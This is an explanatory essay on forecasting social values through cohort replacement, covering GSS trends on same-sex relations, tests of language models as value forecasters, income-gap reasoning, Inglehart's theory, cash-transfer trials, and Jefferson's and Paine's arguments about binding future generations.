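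In the GSS panels, some views appear to settle early in adult life. Kiley and Vaisey found that updating differed consistently by age on 22 items, and that people aged 30 or under updated more on most of them. For trust in other people and for identifying as liberal or conservative, they found no evidence of updating after 30. People over 30 updated more on eight items, including whether aging parents should live with their children, a question that many people may not face until later in life. On most abortion questions, views seemed to have settled before 18, the youngest age the survey covers.

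Keskintürk (2026), in *Generational Imprinting*, followed one such process as it happened. After a police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020 and protests spread across the United States, white Americans aged 18 to 24 became less favorable to the police by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shift was 0.06 among those aged 25 to 34 and about 0.02 among those over 50. It also lasted longer among some of the young. Young Democrats moved by 0.19 and young Independents by 0.12, and both groups kept their new views for at least the six months covered by the largest survey. A smaller panel suggests that the change lasted four years. Young Republicans moved by 0.07 at first, then returned almost to their earlier views.

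The event set a new cohort apart from its elders and also divided the cohort, but the averages alone would show only the first effect. Keskintürk's explanation is that people accept the interpretations their own political side offers, and that these interpretations last longer in young people because they have fewer existing opinions to compete with them. The surveys do not show whether young Democrats considered evidence about policing, which would suggest persuasion, or mainly noticed where their side stood, which would suggest conformity.

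Parents may also shape a new cohort's values, as the research on family size showed. To separate their influence from persuasion, researchers would need to interview people from well before age 18 into adulthood, recording both their parents' views and the arguments they themselves encounter. Kiley and Vaisey call for more panels of adolescents, which remain rare. Randomized school programs with follow-ups ten years later would give stronger evidence that reasons, and not only upbringing, had shaped people's values.

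## Projecting values forward and testing the projection

To forecast a population's values, an analyst has to say what today's adults will think in the future and what the people who join them will think. Cohort-by-cohort projection keeps these two guesses apart:

1. Record each cohort's share of the adult population and its average answer.
2. Move every cohort forward to the target date, so that its members are older.
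3. Remove the people expected to die, using death rates for each age, and allow for migration.
4. Add the cohorts that will have reached adulthood.
5. Assign each cohort a value and take the average, weighted by the new shares.

Steps 2 to 4 are fairly reliable over twenty years, because nearly everyone who will be an adult by then is already alive. Most of the uncertainty is in step 5. Analysts usually assign each existing cohort its last measured average and have to assume a figure for the newcomers.

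In the 60/40/20 table, the cohorts present in 2020 had approval of 80%, 60% and 40%. By 2040 the 40% cohort will have died. If the newcomers enter at 80%, like the newest adults of 2020, overall approval will be the average of 80, 80 and 60, or about 73%. If they enter 20 points higher than the cohort before them, as every cohort in the table did, overall approval will be 80%.

The assumption about newcomers matters more the further ahead the projection goes. Newcomers since the 2020 survey make up a third of adults in 2040, two-thirds in 2060 and all of them in 2080.

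### When the forecast depends on the explanation

The table fits both the cohort explanation, in which people keep the values they enter with, and the aging explanation, in which growing older lowers approval while events raise it. Whether an analyst needs to choose between them depends on the forecast.

| Age group | 2020 | 2040 if every trend continues (either explanation) | 2040 if events stop and newcomers enter at 80%: cohort explanation | The same: aging explanation |
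|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–39 | 80% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 40–59 | 60% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| 60–79 | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| All adults | 60% | 80% | 73% | 60% |

If every trend continues, both explanations predict 80%. With an unchanged mix of ages, the population's average moves by p + c every 20 years, and the data fix that sum at 20 points. Fosse and Winship note that linear extrapolation therefore avoids the identification problem. But extending the trends one more step would put approval among the youngest adults of 2060 at an impossible 120%.

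A conditional forecast, which assumes that one of the causes stops, still depends on the effect of aging. If events stop affecting approval after 2020 and newcomers enter at 80%, two-thirds of the adults of 2040 will be people who have aged 20 years since the last survey. Overall approval will then be 73.3 + ⅔a, where a is the effect of 20 years of aging. An analyst who can defend the assumption that this aging lowers approval by 0 to 5 points can forecast 70% to 73%. An analyst who can only narrow the drop to between 0 and 20 points has to report 60% to 73%.

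### The assumption that cohorts keep their values

An analyst who projects each existing cohort at its last measured average assumes that a + p will be zero from now on. A flat record cannot confirm this, because aging and events may have cancelled each other out so far, and the projection will fail if one of them stops.

The assumption has also failed badly in practice. In Kranjac and Wagmiller's figures, turnover raised American acceptance of same-sex relations by 4.8 points between 1973 and 1991, or about 0.27 points a year. An analyst in 1991 who extended that rate and held every cohort's views constant would have projected a rise of about 7 points by 2018, but the actual rise was 43.5 points. Even an analyst who knew that later turnover would add about 13 points would have missed 30 points of change within cohorts.

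An analyst who tried the obvious remedy in 2021, measuring the trend within cohorts and extending that too, would have been wrong in the other direction.

### The reversal between 2021 and 2024

*Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) reports that the share of General Social Survey (GSS) respondents calling same-sex relations "not wrong at all" fell from 62% in 2021 to 55% in 2024, and that it fell in every age group.

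| Age group | 2021 | 2024 | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 79% | 69% | 10 |
| 30–44 | 68% | 61% | 7 |
| 45–64 | 61% | 51% | 10 |
| 65 and over | 53% | 45% | 8 |

Turnover cannot explain this. At the rate used in the invented countries, about 5% of adults are replaced in three years, so even if every adult who died had been accepting and no newcomer was, turnover would have lowered the average by only 5 points. If those who died resembled the over-65s of 2021 and those who came of age resembled that year's under-30s, turnover raised acceptance by 1.3 points, which is 5% of the 26-point gap between the two groups. If the newcomers instead resembled the less accepting under-30s of 2024, turnover still raised it by 0.8 points. In either case, acceptance within cohorts must have fallen by more than the total, by roughly 8 or 9 points.

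The age groups do not contain the same people at both dates. About a quarter of the 18–29 group in 2024 had been too young for the 2021 survey, so their arrival could explain some of that group's fall in acceptance. In the older groups, replacement pushed acceptance up, because the people who aged into each group came from a younger, more accepting group.

Ghenis suggests that the fall may be short-term noise, but it is too large to be sampling error alone. The General Social Survey's *homosex* entry lists 2,611 usable answers in 2021. If a similar proportion of the 2024 sample answered, the margin of error on the difference is about 3 points, or perhaps 4 after allowing for the survey's complex design. Ghenis's percentages for 2018, 2021 and 2022 match the entry's raw counts without survey weights, so the series appears to be unweighted. The lack of weighting made little difference in 2021,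 for which Demo Memo (2022) gives 61%.

### Survey methods or backlash

Ghenis also suggests that the survey's move to the web may explain part of the fall, since people may admit disapproval more readily online than to an interviewer. The dates do not fit this explanation, because acceptance was highest in 2021, when the survey was mainly on the web, and the GSS moved partly back to in-person interviews in 2022. *Exploring Web and Face-to-face Sequential Data Collection Designs* (Wells, Christian and colleagues, 2024) reports that 46% of 2022 respondents answered on the web and 44% in person, so Ghenis's description of 2022 and 2024 as "primarily web" is wrong for 2022.

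NORC repeated the 2022 design in 2024, again randomly assigning households to be offered either the web questionnaire or an interviewer first. Web-first households supplied 57% of respondents in 2022 and 54% in 2024, according to the General Social Survey's *modesequence* entry. Yet acceptance fell from 61% to 55% between the two rounds, which is most of the decline.

NORC's *Mode Sensitivity in the 2022 GSS* also lists this question among those less likely to be sensitive to the interview method. This evidence is helpful but limited, because respondents partly chose how to answer. The method matters for many other questions. *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* compared 143 attitude items and found that on 70% of them, in-person and telephone answers were closer than web answers to the 2016–2018 results.

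Polls by other organizations also show a decline. The Gallup figures below come from Gallup (2025), whose latest poll was by telephone, and *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (Gallup, 2026).

| Year | GSS: not wrong at all | Gallup: morally acceptable | Gallup: same-sex marriage should be valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 57% | 67% | 67% |
| 2021 | 62% | 69% | 70% |
| 2022 | 61% | 71% | 71% |
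| 2023 | – | 64% | 71% |
| 2024 | 55% | 64% | 69% |
| 2025 | – | 64% | 68% |
| 2026 | – | 62% | 65% |

PRRI (2026), a research institute that surveys American values, found that support for same-sex marriage was 65% in 2025. *Survey Shows Support for Same-Sex Marriage Declining* (McCarthy, 2024) reports that it was 69% in 2022. A real change of opinion is much more likely than an artifact of GSS methods, because three organizations found a decline and the one Gallup found continued into 2026.

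The evidence for a backlash, or a reaction against earlier gains, is the timing and the split between parties. Gallup finds that moral acceptance among Republicans fell by 21 points from 2022 to 2026, to 35%, while Democrats hardly changed. It notes that conservative leaders were campaigning against diversity programs in these years. The GSS shows a broader decline between 2021 and 2024, of 7 points among Republicans, 5 among Democrats and 2 among independents. These party figures are less reliable than the total, because NORC lists party identification as likely to be sensitive to interview method.

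Backlash is therefore a plausible explanation, but repeated cross-sections cannot establish it. Some accepting Republicans may have left the party, which would lower the party's average without changing anyone's mind. A panel that follows the same people over time could distinguish backlash from these departures.

The decline also casts doubt on the usual assumption in projections that each new cohort will be more supportive than the last. PRRI reports that support for same-sex marriage has grown steadily across older age groups but not among adults under 30. The Advocate, citing the same research, reports that support among people aged 18 to 29 for laws against anti-LGBTQ discrimination fell from 80% in 2015 to 70% in 2025, mainly because of young Republicans.

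### Language models as forecasters

Ghenis mainly wanted to find out whether language models can forecast such changes. Ghenis gave the models a question's past results as a list of years and percentages and asked for a single number. In the cleanest test, GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, predicted the 2024 results from figures up to 2021. It did worse than much simpler methods for same-sex relations.

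| Method | Forecast for 2024 | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No change since 2021 | 62% | 7 |
| Turnover only, at the rate estimated above | 63% | 9 |
| Straight line through 2018 and 2021 | 67% | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 14 |

GPT-4o gave a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 72%, and the actual figure was 54.7%. Its forecast of 73% support for legalizing marijuana was closer to the actual figure of 68.5%, but that figure also fell outside its interval.

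The prompt made a reversal hard to foresee by casting the model as a social scientist in 2021 and leaving out the 2022 GSS figure, which had been public since May 2023. Gallup's sharp drop was also public, and Downey (2023) had already compared it with the GSS, where the long-term trend still looked intact. The test therefore shows more about how GPT-4o extends a series of numbers than about what it could do with all the evidence available at the time.

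Ghenis also had an older model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, predict the 2024 answers to 16 GSS questions from a 2010 starting point. The question on same-sex relations was not among them. The model's average error was 6.4 points, compared with 9.2 for assuming no change, and both averages match the study's table of results. According to the text, the model got the direction right on 15 questions, but the table marks only 14 as correct. One of the other two was the share of people who call themselves liberal, which rounded to 29% in both years, so there was no direction to predict and the fairest count is 14 out of 15.

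Even that score is less impressive than it sounds, because 13 of the 15 answers moved in the direction Ghenis codes as liberal. A rule predicting that every answer would become more liberal would have scored 13. The model also forecast changes of no more than 3 points from the 2010 figure on 14 of the 16 questions. The two larger changes it forecast, on health spending and marijuana, account for almost half of its advantage over assuming no change.

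This was also not a true fourteen-year forecast. The model's training data ran to September 2021 and may have included GSS results up to 2018, a problem Ghenis partly acknowledges by warning of contamination. In the introduction, Ghenis claims an advantage of 2.2 times over standard time-series methods, but the results support only a 1.44-times advantage over assuming no change.

### Tests of newer models

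Three studies from 2026 test how well language models represent changing values. Most of the models are newer than Ghenis's.

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash) on 40 countries. Each model estimated how people in a given country and year had answered ten World Values Survey questions. The study then placed the real and estimated answers on a two-dimensional map, with one axis running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. In the ten countries that had moved in a clear direction, the estimates reproduced between 45% and 68% of the distance moved, depending on the model.

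Six countries had reversed course, which gave 24 combinations of country and model. Daryani and colleagues counted a reversal as reproduced if the model turned sharply at the right survey and covered at least half the real distance. Only four of the 24 passed. The models mostly failed to reproduce past reversals, and predicting future ones is presumably harder.

*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,360 pairs of surveys, each pair covering the same question in the same country at two dates. It asked six models, including GPT-5.4, to predict the full distribution of answers in both years. Where opinion had changed at least moderately, both predictions were closer to the same survey in 80% to 87% of pairs, as if opinion had hardly changed. When the change was larger, the models predicted its direction better but captured a smaller share of its size. They got the direction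 right for 82% to 94% of large changes on family and life priorities, but for only about half of those on democracy and social inequality, which is no better than guessing. Naming the year in the question worsened the predictions about as often as it improved them.

Training a model specifically for the task may help. Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Snapshots*, trained models to predict a group's answer in the next World Values Survey round from its answer in the previous one, for groups in China and the United States defined by sex, age, education and income. Their best results improved on an untrained model by 31% on questions used in training and 34% on new ones. Three features of the design limit what this means for forecasting:

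- The groups are age brackets. Americans aged 18 to 44 in 2017 were not all in that bracket in 2011, so the predictions mix turnover with changes of mind.
- The target is each group's most common answer. Saha and colleagues found that this stayed the same in 68% of the cases where opinion had shifted, so repeating the previous answer would often be right.
- One version of the method also uses news events from between the two surveys. A forecaster looking ahead would first have to predict the events.

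All three studies test models on surveys from years before the models' release, so good scores could partly reflect memorized results. A stricter test would use forecasts recorded before the surveys are conducted. Ghenis has published such forecasts from GPT-4o, including 66% acceptance of same-sex relations in 2030, 75% in 2050 and 80% in 2100. The 80% interval is 22 points wide for both 2050 and 2100, although almost none of the adults of 2100 are adults today. For marijuana, the interval's upper limit in both years is 103%, which is impossible for a share of people.

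For the 2030 forecast to hold, acceptance would have to rise almost 2 points a year from its 2024 level, about as fast as it rose between 2010 and 2021. At that rate, acceptance should be about 59% in the next GSS round, if it takes place in 2026, compared with about 56% from turnover alone. In Gallup's May 2026 poll, moral acceptance was still falling.

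## Reading future values from the gap between income groups

Some forecasts compare groups at a single date instead of using a trend. Ghenis, who tested language models as forecasters, compares rich and poor Americans in this way. In the 2024 General Social Survey, the share who called same-sex relations "not wrong at all" rose with family income.

| Quarter of respondents | Median family income, adjusted for inflation | Not wrong at all |
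|---|---|---|
| Poorest | $7,700 | 43% |
| Second | $31,000 | 54% |
| Third | $56,000 | 61% |
| Richest | $139,000 | 67% |

Ghenis describes the 24-point gap between the poorest and richest quarters as "headroom" for values to move if AI makes everyone richer. Ghenis reasons that today's high earners already live roughly as average people would in an economy of AI-driven abundance, so their answers indicate what average people would come to think.

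Ghenis also cautions that the correlation doesn't establish that rising incomes change values, since education or city life may explain it. A single survey can support only this cautious reading. Yet in the same paper Ghenis writes that the pattern "isn't just correlation" and recommends using income gaps as a stand-in for the end of scarcity.

The inference needs four premises:

1. Income causes the difference between the groups.
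2. It acts on adults, so their values change soon after their incomes do.
3. Absolute income matters, and not a person's rank compared with others.
4. The relation continues at incomes above those in the survey.

### How much change the gap implies

Even if all four premises hold, acceptance in the population as a whole would rise by only 11 points, from about 56%, the average of the four quarters, to 67%, the level in the richest quarter. Only the poorest quarter would rise by 24 points.

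Those figures also span a very large rise in income, from $7,700 to $139,000, which is an 18-fold increase, or just over four doublings. The gap therefore amounts to about 6 points per doubling, and an economy that doubled everyone's income would raise acceptance by roughly that much.

Larger income increases take the forecast outside the observed range. If every income quadrupled, the poorest quarter would earn about what the second quarter earns now, and its acceptance would rise to 54%. But the richest quarter's median income would be $556,000, and the table doesn't show how people would answer at that level. Two forecasts fit the table equally well. The overall increase in acceptance would be about 7 points if acceptance stops rising at 67%, or about 10 if it keeps rising with each doubling of income as fast as it does between the third and richest quarters.

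### Whether income causes the gap

A gap between income groups can arise even if income has no effect. Suppose that 75% of graduates and 45% of other people approve of a practice, whatever they earn, and that graduates make up 10% of the poorest quarter and 70% of the richest.

- Approval in the poorest quarter: 0.1 × 75 + 0.9 × 45 = 48%
- Approval in the richest quarter: 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 45 = 66%

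The gap between income groups is 18 points, but doubling everyone's pay would not change anyone's answer. An analyst who compared the income groups separately among graduates and non-graduates would find no gap.

Adjusting for education can also remove too much. Higher incomes may allow more people to go to college, and college may make them more approving. Part of the gap would then be a real but indirect effect of income. Suppose 40% of adults in the invented country are graduates and prosperity raises that share to 50%. Approval rises by 3 points if college changes people's views, but stays the same if college only attracts people who already approve. The analyst has to decide which is closer to the truth before choosing what to hold constant.

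Age and year of birth complicate the comparison further. Retired people often have low incomes, and in 2024 only 45% of Americans aged 65 and over accepted same-sex relations. Suppose they make up 35% of the poorest quarter and 10% of the richest, and that 60% of everyone younger is accepting. The difference in age alone would produce a gap of about 4 points. But students also have low incomes and belong to the most accepting age group, so a large number of them would narrow the gap. Family income also includes a spouse's earnings, so comparing income groups partly means comparing married people with single people.

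The historical record is a harder problem for the inference. In the series Ghenis uses, only 13% of Americans accepted same-sex relations in 1990. The poorest quarter of Americans in 2024 had much lower incomes than most Americans in 1990, but were more than three times as likely to accept same-sex relations. Income may still make some difference at any given date, but other causes have changed opinion much more.

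The timing doesn't match income growth closely either. Between 1973 and 1991, American output per person grew by more than a third after inflation, while acceptance rose by only 3.5 points. This is an imperfect test because typical households gained much less than the average. But Fernández, Parsa and Viarengo, as summarized in National Affairs' *Causal Relationships*, found that the change in opinion began with a sharp increase in approval in 1992–93. The increase came just after a recession and was too sudden for a gradual rise in incomes to explain.

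### Inglehart's two hypotheses

The best-known argument that prosperity changes values comes from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, whose work Ghenis cites. His *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (2008) combines two hypotheses.

The scarcity hypothesis is that people give priority to their most pressing needs. When survival is uncertain, they put economic and physical security first, and Inglehart calls these priorities materialist. When they can take survival for granted, they care more about autonomy, self-expression and quality of life, which he calls postmaterialist priorities.

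The socialization hypothesis is that people's basic values largely reflect conditions before they became adults, and don't adjust as soon as their circumstances change. A society's values therefore change mainly through population replacement.

In 1971, Inglehart's *The Silent Revolution in Europe* predicted that if affluence produces new values, they should appear first in the upper middle class and reach workers and farmers only after a considerable delay. This prediction resembles the inference from income gaps.

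Inglehart's early evidence was a gap between age groups. In surveys of six Western European countries in 1970, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by 12 to 1 among people aged 65 and over, but postmaterialists were slightly more numerous among those under 25. Inglehart followed the same cohorts until 2006 to find out whether the young would become materialists as they aged, and the cohorts did not become more materialist overall. Across the six countries, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by four to one in the early 1970s, but by 2006 postmaterialists were slightly ahead.

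The forecast from the age gap therefore succeeded, and Inglehart concludes that there is no evidence that aging changes people's values. That conclusion is too strong, because rising prosperity may have hidden a tendency for people to become more materialist as they age.

### How long an effect in youth would take

If prosperity acts only on the young, the population's values will change slowly. In the invented countries used so far, a third of adults are replaced in 20 years, so a 24-point effect would raise the average by about 8 points in that time. The full effect for the American population is 11 points, so at the same rate of replacement the national average would rise by less than 4 points.

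Even this timetable is optimistic, because it counts everyone who comes of age after the boom begins as having grown up in prosperity. Someone who turns 20 in the boom's first year grew up before it. Inglehart allows 15 or 20 years before people who grew up in prosperity start to enter the electorate. Most of the 8 points would then come between the twentieth and fortieth years.

The socialization hypothesis also implies that Ghenis compares the wrong groups. If childhood conditions shape values, the relevant gap is between people who grew up rich and people who grew up poor. Current income is an unreliable proxy for childhood wealth, because some high earners grew up poor and many students from rich families have little income of their own.

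### Evidence that adults change too

Adults may respond sooner than Inglehart's theory suggests. Tormos (2012), in *Postmaterialist Values and Adult Political Learning*, examined the same six countries from 1970 to 1999. The surveys asked people to choose their country's two most important goals from a list of four:

- maintaining order
- fighting rising prices
- giving people more say in government decisions
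- protecting freedom of speech

People who chose the first two count as materialists, and people who chose the last two count as postmaterialists. The index is the percentage of postmaterialists minus the percentage of materialists.

To separate turnover from change within cohorts, Tormos calculated how the index would have moved if the cohorts of 1970 had kept their original sizes and nobody had joined them. A straight line fitted to the real figures rose by 26.8 points, while one fitted to the hypothetical figures rose by 16.9 to 20.5 points, depending on how Tormos treated the oldest cohorts. Tormos concludes that 63% to 76% of the rise came from change within cohorts.

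Those shares depend heavily on the straight lines. The actual index rose from −27.6 in 1970 to −12.3 in 1999, which is 15 points rather than 27. Applying the same method to those two surveys alone, with Tormos's figures for each cohort, gives a rise of only about 4 points without turnover, or roughly a quarter of the total. The higher shares also come from versions that drop the oldest cohorts once they become small. Those cohorts were the most materialist, so dropping them raises the index and brings some turnover back into the calculation.

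The cohort figures nevertheless show that adults' values changed substantially. Among people born between 1926 and 1954, the index fell by about 20 points between 1970 and 1981 and regained about 16 by 1999. Inglehart sees such changes as temporary movements around a stable level in response to economic conditions, especially inflation. Tormos argues that adults keep learning from their circumstances, and that lasting prosperity will therefore produce a lasting trend.

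The wording of the question makes it hard to decide between them. "Fighting rising prices" is one of the four answers, so people may have chosen it in the 1970s because prices were rising, without any change in what they valued.

*The Rhythm of Modernization* (Tormos, 2020) offers broader evidence from surveys in many countries. Many baby boomers who went to church and held conservative moral views when young had left the church and become morally tolerant by their later years. In the United States, most of the rise in acceptance of same-sex relations after 1991 also occurred within cohorts. These trends show that adults can change their moral views, but they do not show that higher incomes were the reason.

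### Giving people money

The most direct way to test whether income changes people's values is to give money to a randomly chosen group. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports on a trial in which nonprofits gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 people received $50 a month.

The recipients' political preferences largely stayed the same, and the result is clearest for economic policy. In ordinary surveys, richer Americans are more conservative on economic questions, so an analyst relying on that gap would have expected the payments to make recipients more conservative. They did not, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the gap suggested.

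The trial's analysis plan, *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*, also lists a measure of social conservatism based on questions about same-sex marriage, abortion and immigration. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, the trial organizers' summary, policy opinions did not change significantly.

A few other attitudes did change. Recipients became about 2 points warmer towards their own and other racial groups on a scale of 0 to 100, and slightly warmer towards some politicians. The researchers suggest that the money improved people's mood, which affected how they judged things unrelated to the money. There was also some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important.

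The result on social attitudes is weaker evidence than the result on economic ones. Recipients got an extra $11,400 a year, a 38% increase for a household with an income of $30,000. At 6 points per doubling, Ghenis's figures imply that this would raise acceptance of same-sex relations by only about 3 points. A simple comparison of 1,000 recipients with 2,000 controls on a yes-or-no question has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so a trial of this size could miss a 3-point effect.

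The design limits the conclusions in other ways:

- **Sample.** Participants were aged 21 to 40, with household incomes of no more than three times the federal poverty level. The trial excluded people in subsidized housing and people receiving certain disability benefits.
- **Duration.** Recipients knew that the payments would end after three years, so they may not have felt secure.
- **Scale.** The recipients were scattered among people who received nothing. If values spread between friends and neighbors, making a whole society richer could have effects that this trial could not detect.
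- **Age.** All the participants were already adults, so the trial did not test whether a prosperous childhood changes values.

Casino payments to Native American families provide some evidence about how extra income affects children. The trial's analysis plan cites studies that link these payments to more schooling and better relations between parents and children. The extra income did not change how often parents voted, but children from the poorer families were more likely to vote as adults. Voting is not a value, but this result fits the idea that money influences people more while they are growing up.

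Lotteries offer another test, because chance decides who wins. The analysis plan cites a 2006 study by Doherty, Gerber and Green, in which winners changed their views on the estate tax, which had become highly relevant to them, but hardly changed their views on other economic issues. Money can evidently change people's opinions when their own interests are at stake, but income seldom gives people a personal stake in whether they approve of others' relationships.

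Cerkez et al. (2024) studied large transfers of assets and cash to poor households in Pakistani villages and found that attitudes to redistribution did not respond either. Households' perceptions did not keep up with their real economic gains, and some early changes in perception had faded four years later. The villages were small and close-knit, so people could see their neighbors' fortunes improve. This makes it less likely that the American results were due only to recipients being scattered.

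There is still a theoretical case for an effect. *The Effect of Income and Wealth on Behavioral Strategies, Personality Traits* argues that having more resources lets people plan further ahead, accept more risk and attend to less urgent needs. It suggests that these differences help explain cultural patterns such as puritanism and authoritarianism. If this is right, the effect may appear only with more money, more time or an earlier start than the trials provided. None of the experiments supports a forecast that adults' social values will change soon after they become richer.

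### Absolute income, rank and security

If the richest quarter is more accepting because its members have high status or feel that they have succeeded, a general rise in income will not change acceptance. Doubling everyone's income, for example, would leave everyone's rank the same.

Balietti, Budjan and Eymess (2023), in *Perceived Relative Income and Preferences for Public Good Provision*, show that beliefs about rank can affect preferences even when income stays the same. They told people in India where they ranked in the income distribution, then measured their support for cleaner air, including real contributions to environmental initiatives. Supporters of right-wing parties contributed less when they learned that they ranked higher than they had thought. Support for cleaner air is a different kind of preference from approval of same-sex relations, but the study shows why an analyst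 can't assume that absolute income is what matters.

Inglehart argues that the crucial factor is how secure people feel, rather than their income or rank. That feeling also depends on the welfare state and on how secure other people feel. In the 2006 data, the two youngest European cohorts were no more postmaterialist than the cohorts before them, despite some economic growth. Inglehart attributes this to inequality, welfare cuts and youth unemployment, which had stopped people from becoming more secure. If AI raised average incomes but left people afraid of losing their jobs, there would be no reason, on Inglehart's theory, to expect values to become more tolerant, and they might become less so.

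Income may also change how much people act on their values without changing the values themselves. Enke, Polborn and Wu (2023), in *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior*, asked 1,198 American voters to divide 100 points among five social and five economic issues by how much each mattered to their vote. People in the highest income category gave each social issue 1.1 points (13%) more than people in the lowest. This gap, too, was measured at a single date, and income by itself explained almost none of the variation between voters.

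Enke and colleagues argue that higher income makes people freer to vote on their values, whatever those values are. They do not claim that poorer people have weaker values. In national election data, the link between higher income and voting Republican was stronger among moral conservatives than among moral liberals. If income is the cause, a general rise in prosperity could intensify political conflict over same-sex relations without changing average opinion.

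### Comparing rich and poor countries

People often reason the same way when they compare countries. In Inglehart's figures, materialists outnumber postmaterialists 55 to 1 in Pakistan, while postmaterialists lead 5 to 1 in Sweden. This difference alone doesn't show that Pakistan will come to resemble Sweden as it grows richer.

The World Values Survey gives little support to a general forecast of this kind. Between 1981 and 2022, the values of the 76 countries with repeated surveys moved further apart on average. They diverged most on tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. The spread between countries on whether homosexuality is justifiable more than doubled. The share of people who thought obedience was an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia but rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

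Countries with similar output per person have held similar values throughout these four decades. But neighboring countries have also become more alike, and the link between wealth and distinctive values is much weaker in Asia than in Europe. On the questions where answers diverged most, the average in Asia stayed roughly stable even though several Asian economies grew very quickly.

Inglehart's theory can accommodate some of this, because it allows for a long delay. In 2008, Inglehart placed India and China in a phase of rising materialism typical of early industrialization. On this account, growth can first move values away from those of rich countries, so extrapolating in a straight line from poor countries to rich ones would give the wrong direction of change for decades.

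The demographer Arland Thornton used the phrase "reading history sideways" for this kind of reasoning, which arranges present-day societies in order of development and treats that order as the history each one passes through. Thornton's main example was the family. Earlier scholars found large households and early marriage in other parts of the world and concluded that northwestern Europe must once have had them too. Historical records later showed that small households and late marriage had been common in northwestern Europe for centuries.

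The inference from income groups likewise uses the values of the richest quarter of people in one country to predict what everyone else there will value. Even if poorer Americans eventually earn what the richest quarter earns today, they will do so in a later decade, after different childhoods and under different political conditions.

### Checks to run before using a gap as a forecast

These checks are written for income groups, but most also apply to gaps between urban and rural people, religious and secular people, or graduates and non-graduates.

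1. **Convert the gap into a forecast.** State how much incomes will rise and for whom, then calculate the change in the whole population's average. The difference between the top and bottom groups is not that change.
2. **Compare similar people.** Recalculate the gap among people with the same year of birth, education, religion, region and family situation. For each characteristic, say whether higher incomes could change it, since holding it constant would then hide part of the effect.
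3. **Test the method on the past.** Take the gap from an old survey and the growth in incomes since then, and use them to "forecast" today's average. If the method fails over the last 30 years, there is little reason to trust it for the next 30.
4. **Follow individuals.** Use a panel to see whether people whose incomes rose changed more than similar people whose incomes did not. Check that the two groups were not already diverging beforehand.
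5. **Look for experiments and lotteries.** Before reading the results, work out how large an effect the gap implies for the sum people received, and whether the study was large enough to detect it.
6. **Separate income from rank and security.** Ask what would happen if everyone's income rose but the order stayed the same, or if incomes rose while jobs became less secure.
7. **Give a timetable.** If the effect acts in youth, calculate how many adults will have grown up under the new conditions by the target date. If it acts on adults, cite evidence that adults changed because of their income.
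8. **Mark the limit of the data.** Report the highest income at which the survey has a reasonable number of respondents, and show how the forecast changes if the trend levels off or reverses beyond it.
9. **Try a value with the opposite gap.** The same method would predict that abundance will make Americans more conservative on economic policy. An analyst who rejects that forecast but accepts the one about same-sex relations should have evidence for treating them differently.

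## Whether cohort replacement is a legitimate source of value change

An accurate forecast of how values will change does not settle whether anyone should follow the change. In Country R, support for assisted dying rose from 30% to 50% because opponents died and supporters came of age. An AI system meant to follow human values could update to 50%, or it could decline to update because no argument had changed anybody's mind. Political thinkers have debated a similar question since the eighteenth century, when the framers of new constitutions had to decide how long their choices should bind people who had no part in making them.

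### The case for counting turnover

The simplest argument for counting turnover is that a population's values are the values of the people in it. By 2020 the oldest cohort in Country R is dead and the youngest has grown up, so 50% is the right figure for the people then living. The new adults' views count as much as anyone else's, whether or not they persuaded the oldest cohort.

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), Jefferson started from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". They may use it and enjoy what it produces, but they may not burden it with debts that their successors must pay. To work out how long a law could bind, he imagined a population that matched a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon. Half of those over 21 at the start would be dead after 18 years and 8 months, and newcomers would then make up half of the adults. Jefferson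 concluded that every law and constitution expires after 19 years. In Country R, the same rule gives 30 years if everybody lives to 80.

Jefferson anticipated the objection that newcomers can always repeal a law they dislike. He replied that the power of repeal is not enough, because factions, bribery and unequal representation obstruct the majority. An old law may therefore survive even when few living people support it.

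Thomas Paine argued similarly in *Rights of Man* (1791), condemning the "presumption of governing beyond the grave" as a form of tyranny. In France, the dramatist Louis-Sébastien Mercier had already proposed that an assembly renew the foundations of society every thirty years (Fernández Sarasola, 2019). The mathematician Condorcet, who drafted a constitution for the revolutionary republic, wanted each generation to have a chance to revise it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The History of Feminism*, he protested when the Convention replaced his draft with a hastily prepared one that the Jacobins supported. The Convention still kept the principle, declaring in Article 28 of its *Declaration of the Rights of Man and Citizen* (1793) that one generation cannot subject future generations to its law. The accompanying constitution never took effect.

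These writers were correcting an oversight in earlier social contract theory. Tremmel (2019) points out in *Whose constitution?* that Hobbes, Rousseau and Kant treated the contract as a single event that no later generation had to repeat. Tremmel calls a generation sovereign if it has a realistic chance to live under constitutional provisions it has chosen, and recommends regular reform commissions instead of Jefferson's proposal that constitutions expire automatically.

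Gosseries (2025), in *Sovereignty across living generations*, defends the priority of the living against the philosopher Alessandro Ferrara, who thinks a constitutional court must represent a people's past generations as well as its present one. Gosseries relies on two principles. Under the "last word", people's later decisions outrank their earlier ones, as when a patient rewrites instructions for future medical care. Under the "living word", people should have power over a decision in proportion to how much it affects them. Today's decisions cannot significantly affect the dead, so the dead should have no say in them. Applied to values, the last word supports following changes within cohorts, and the living word supports following changes from cohort replacement.

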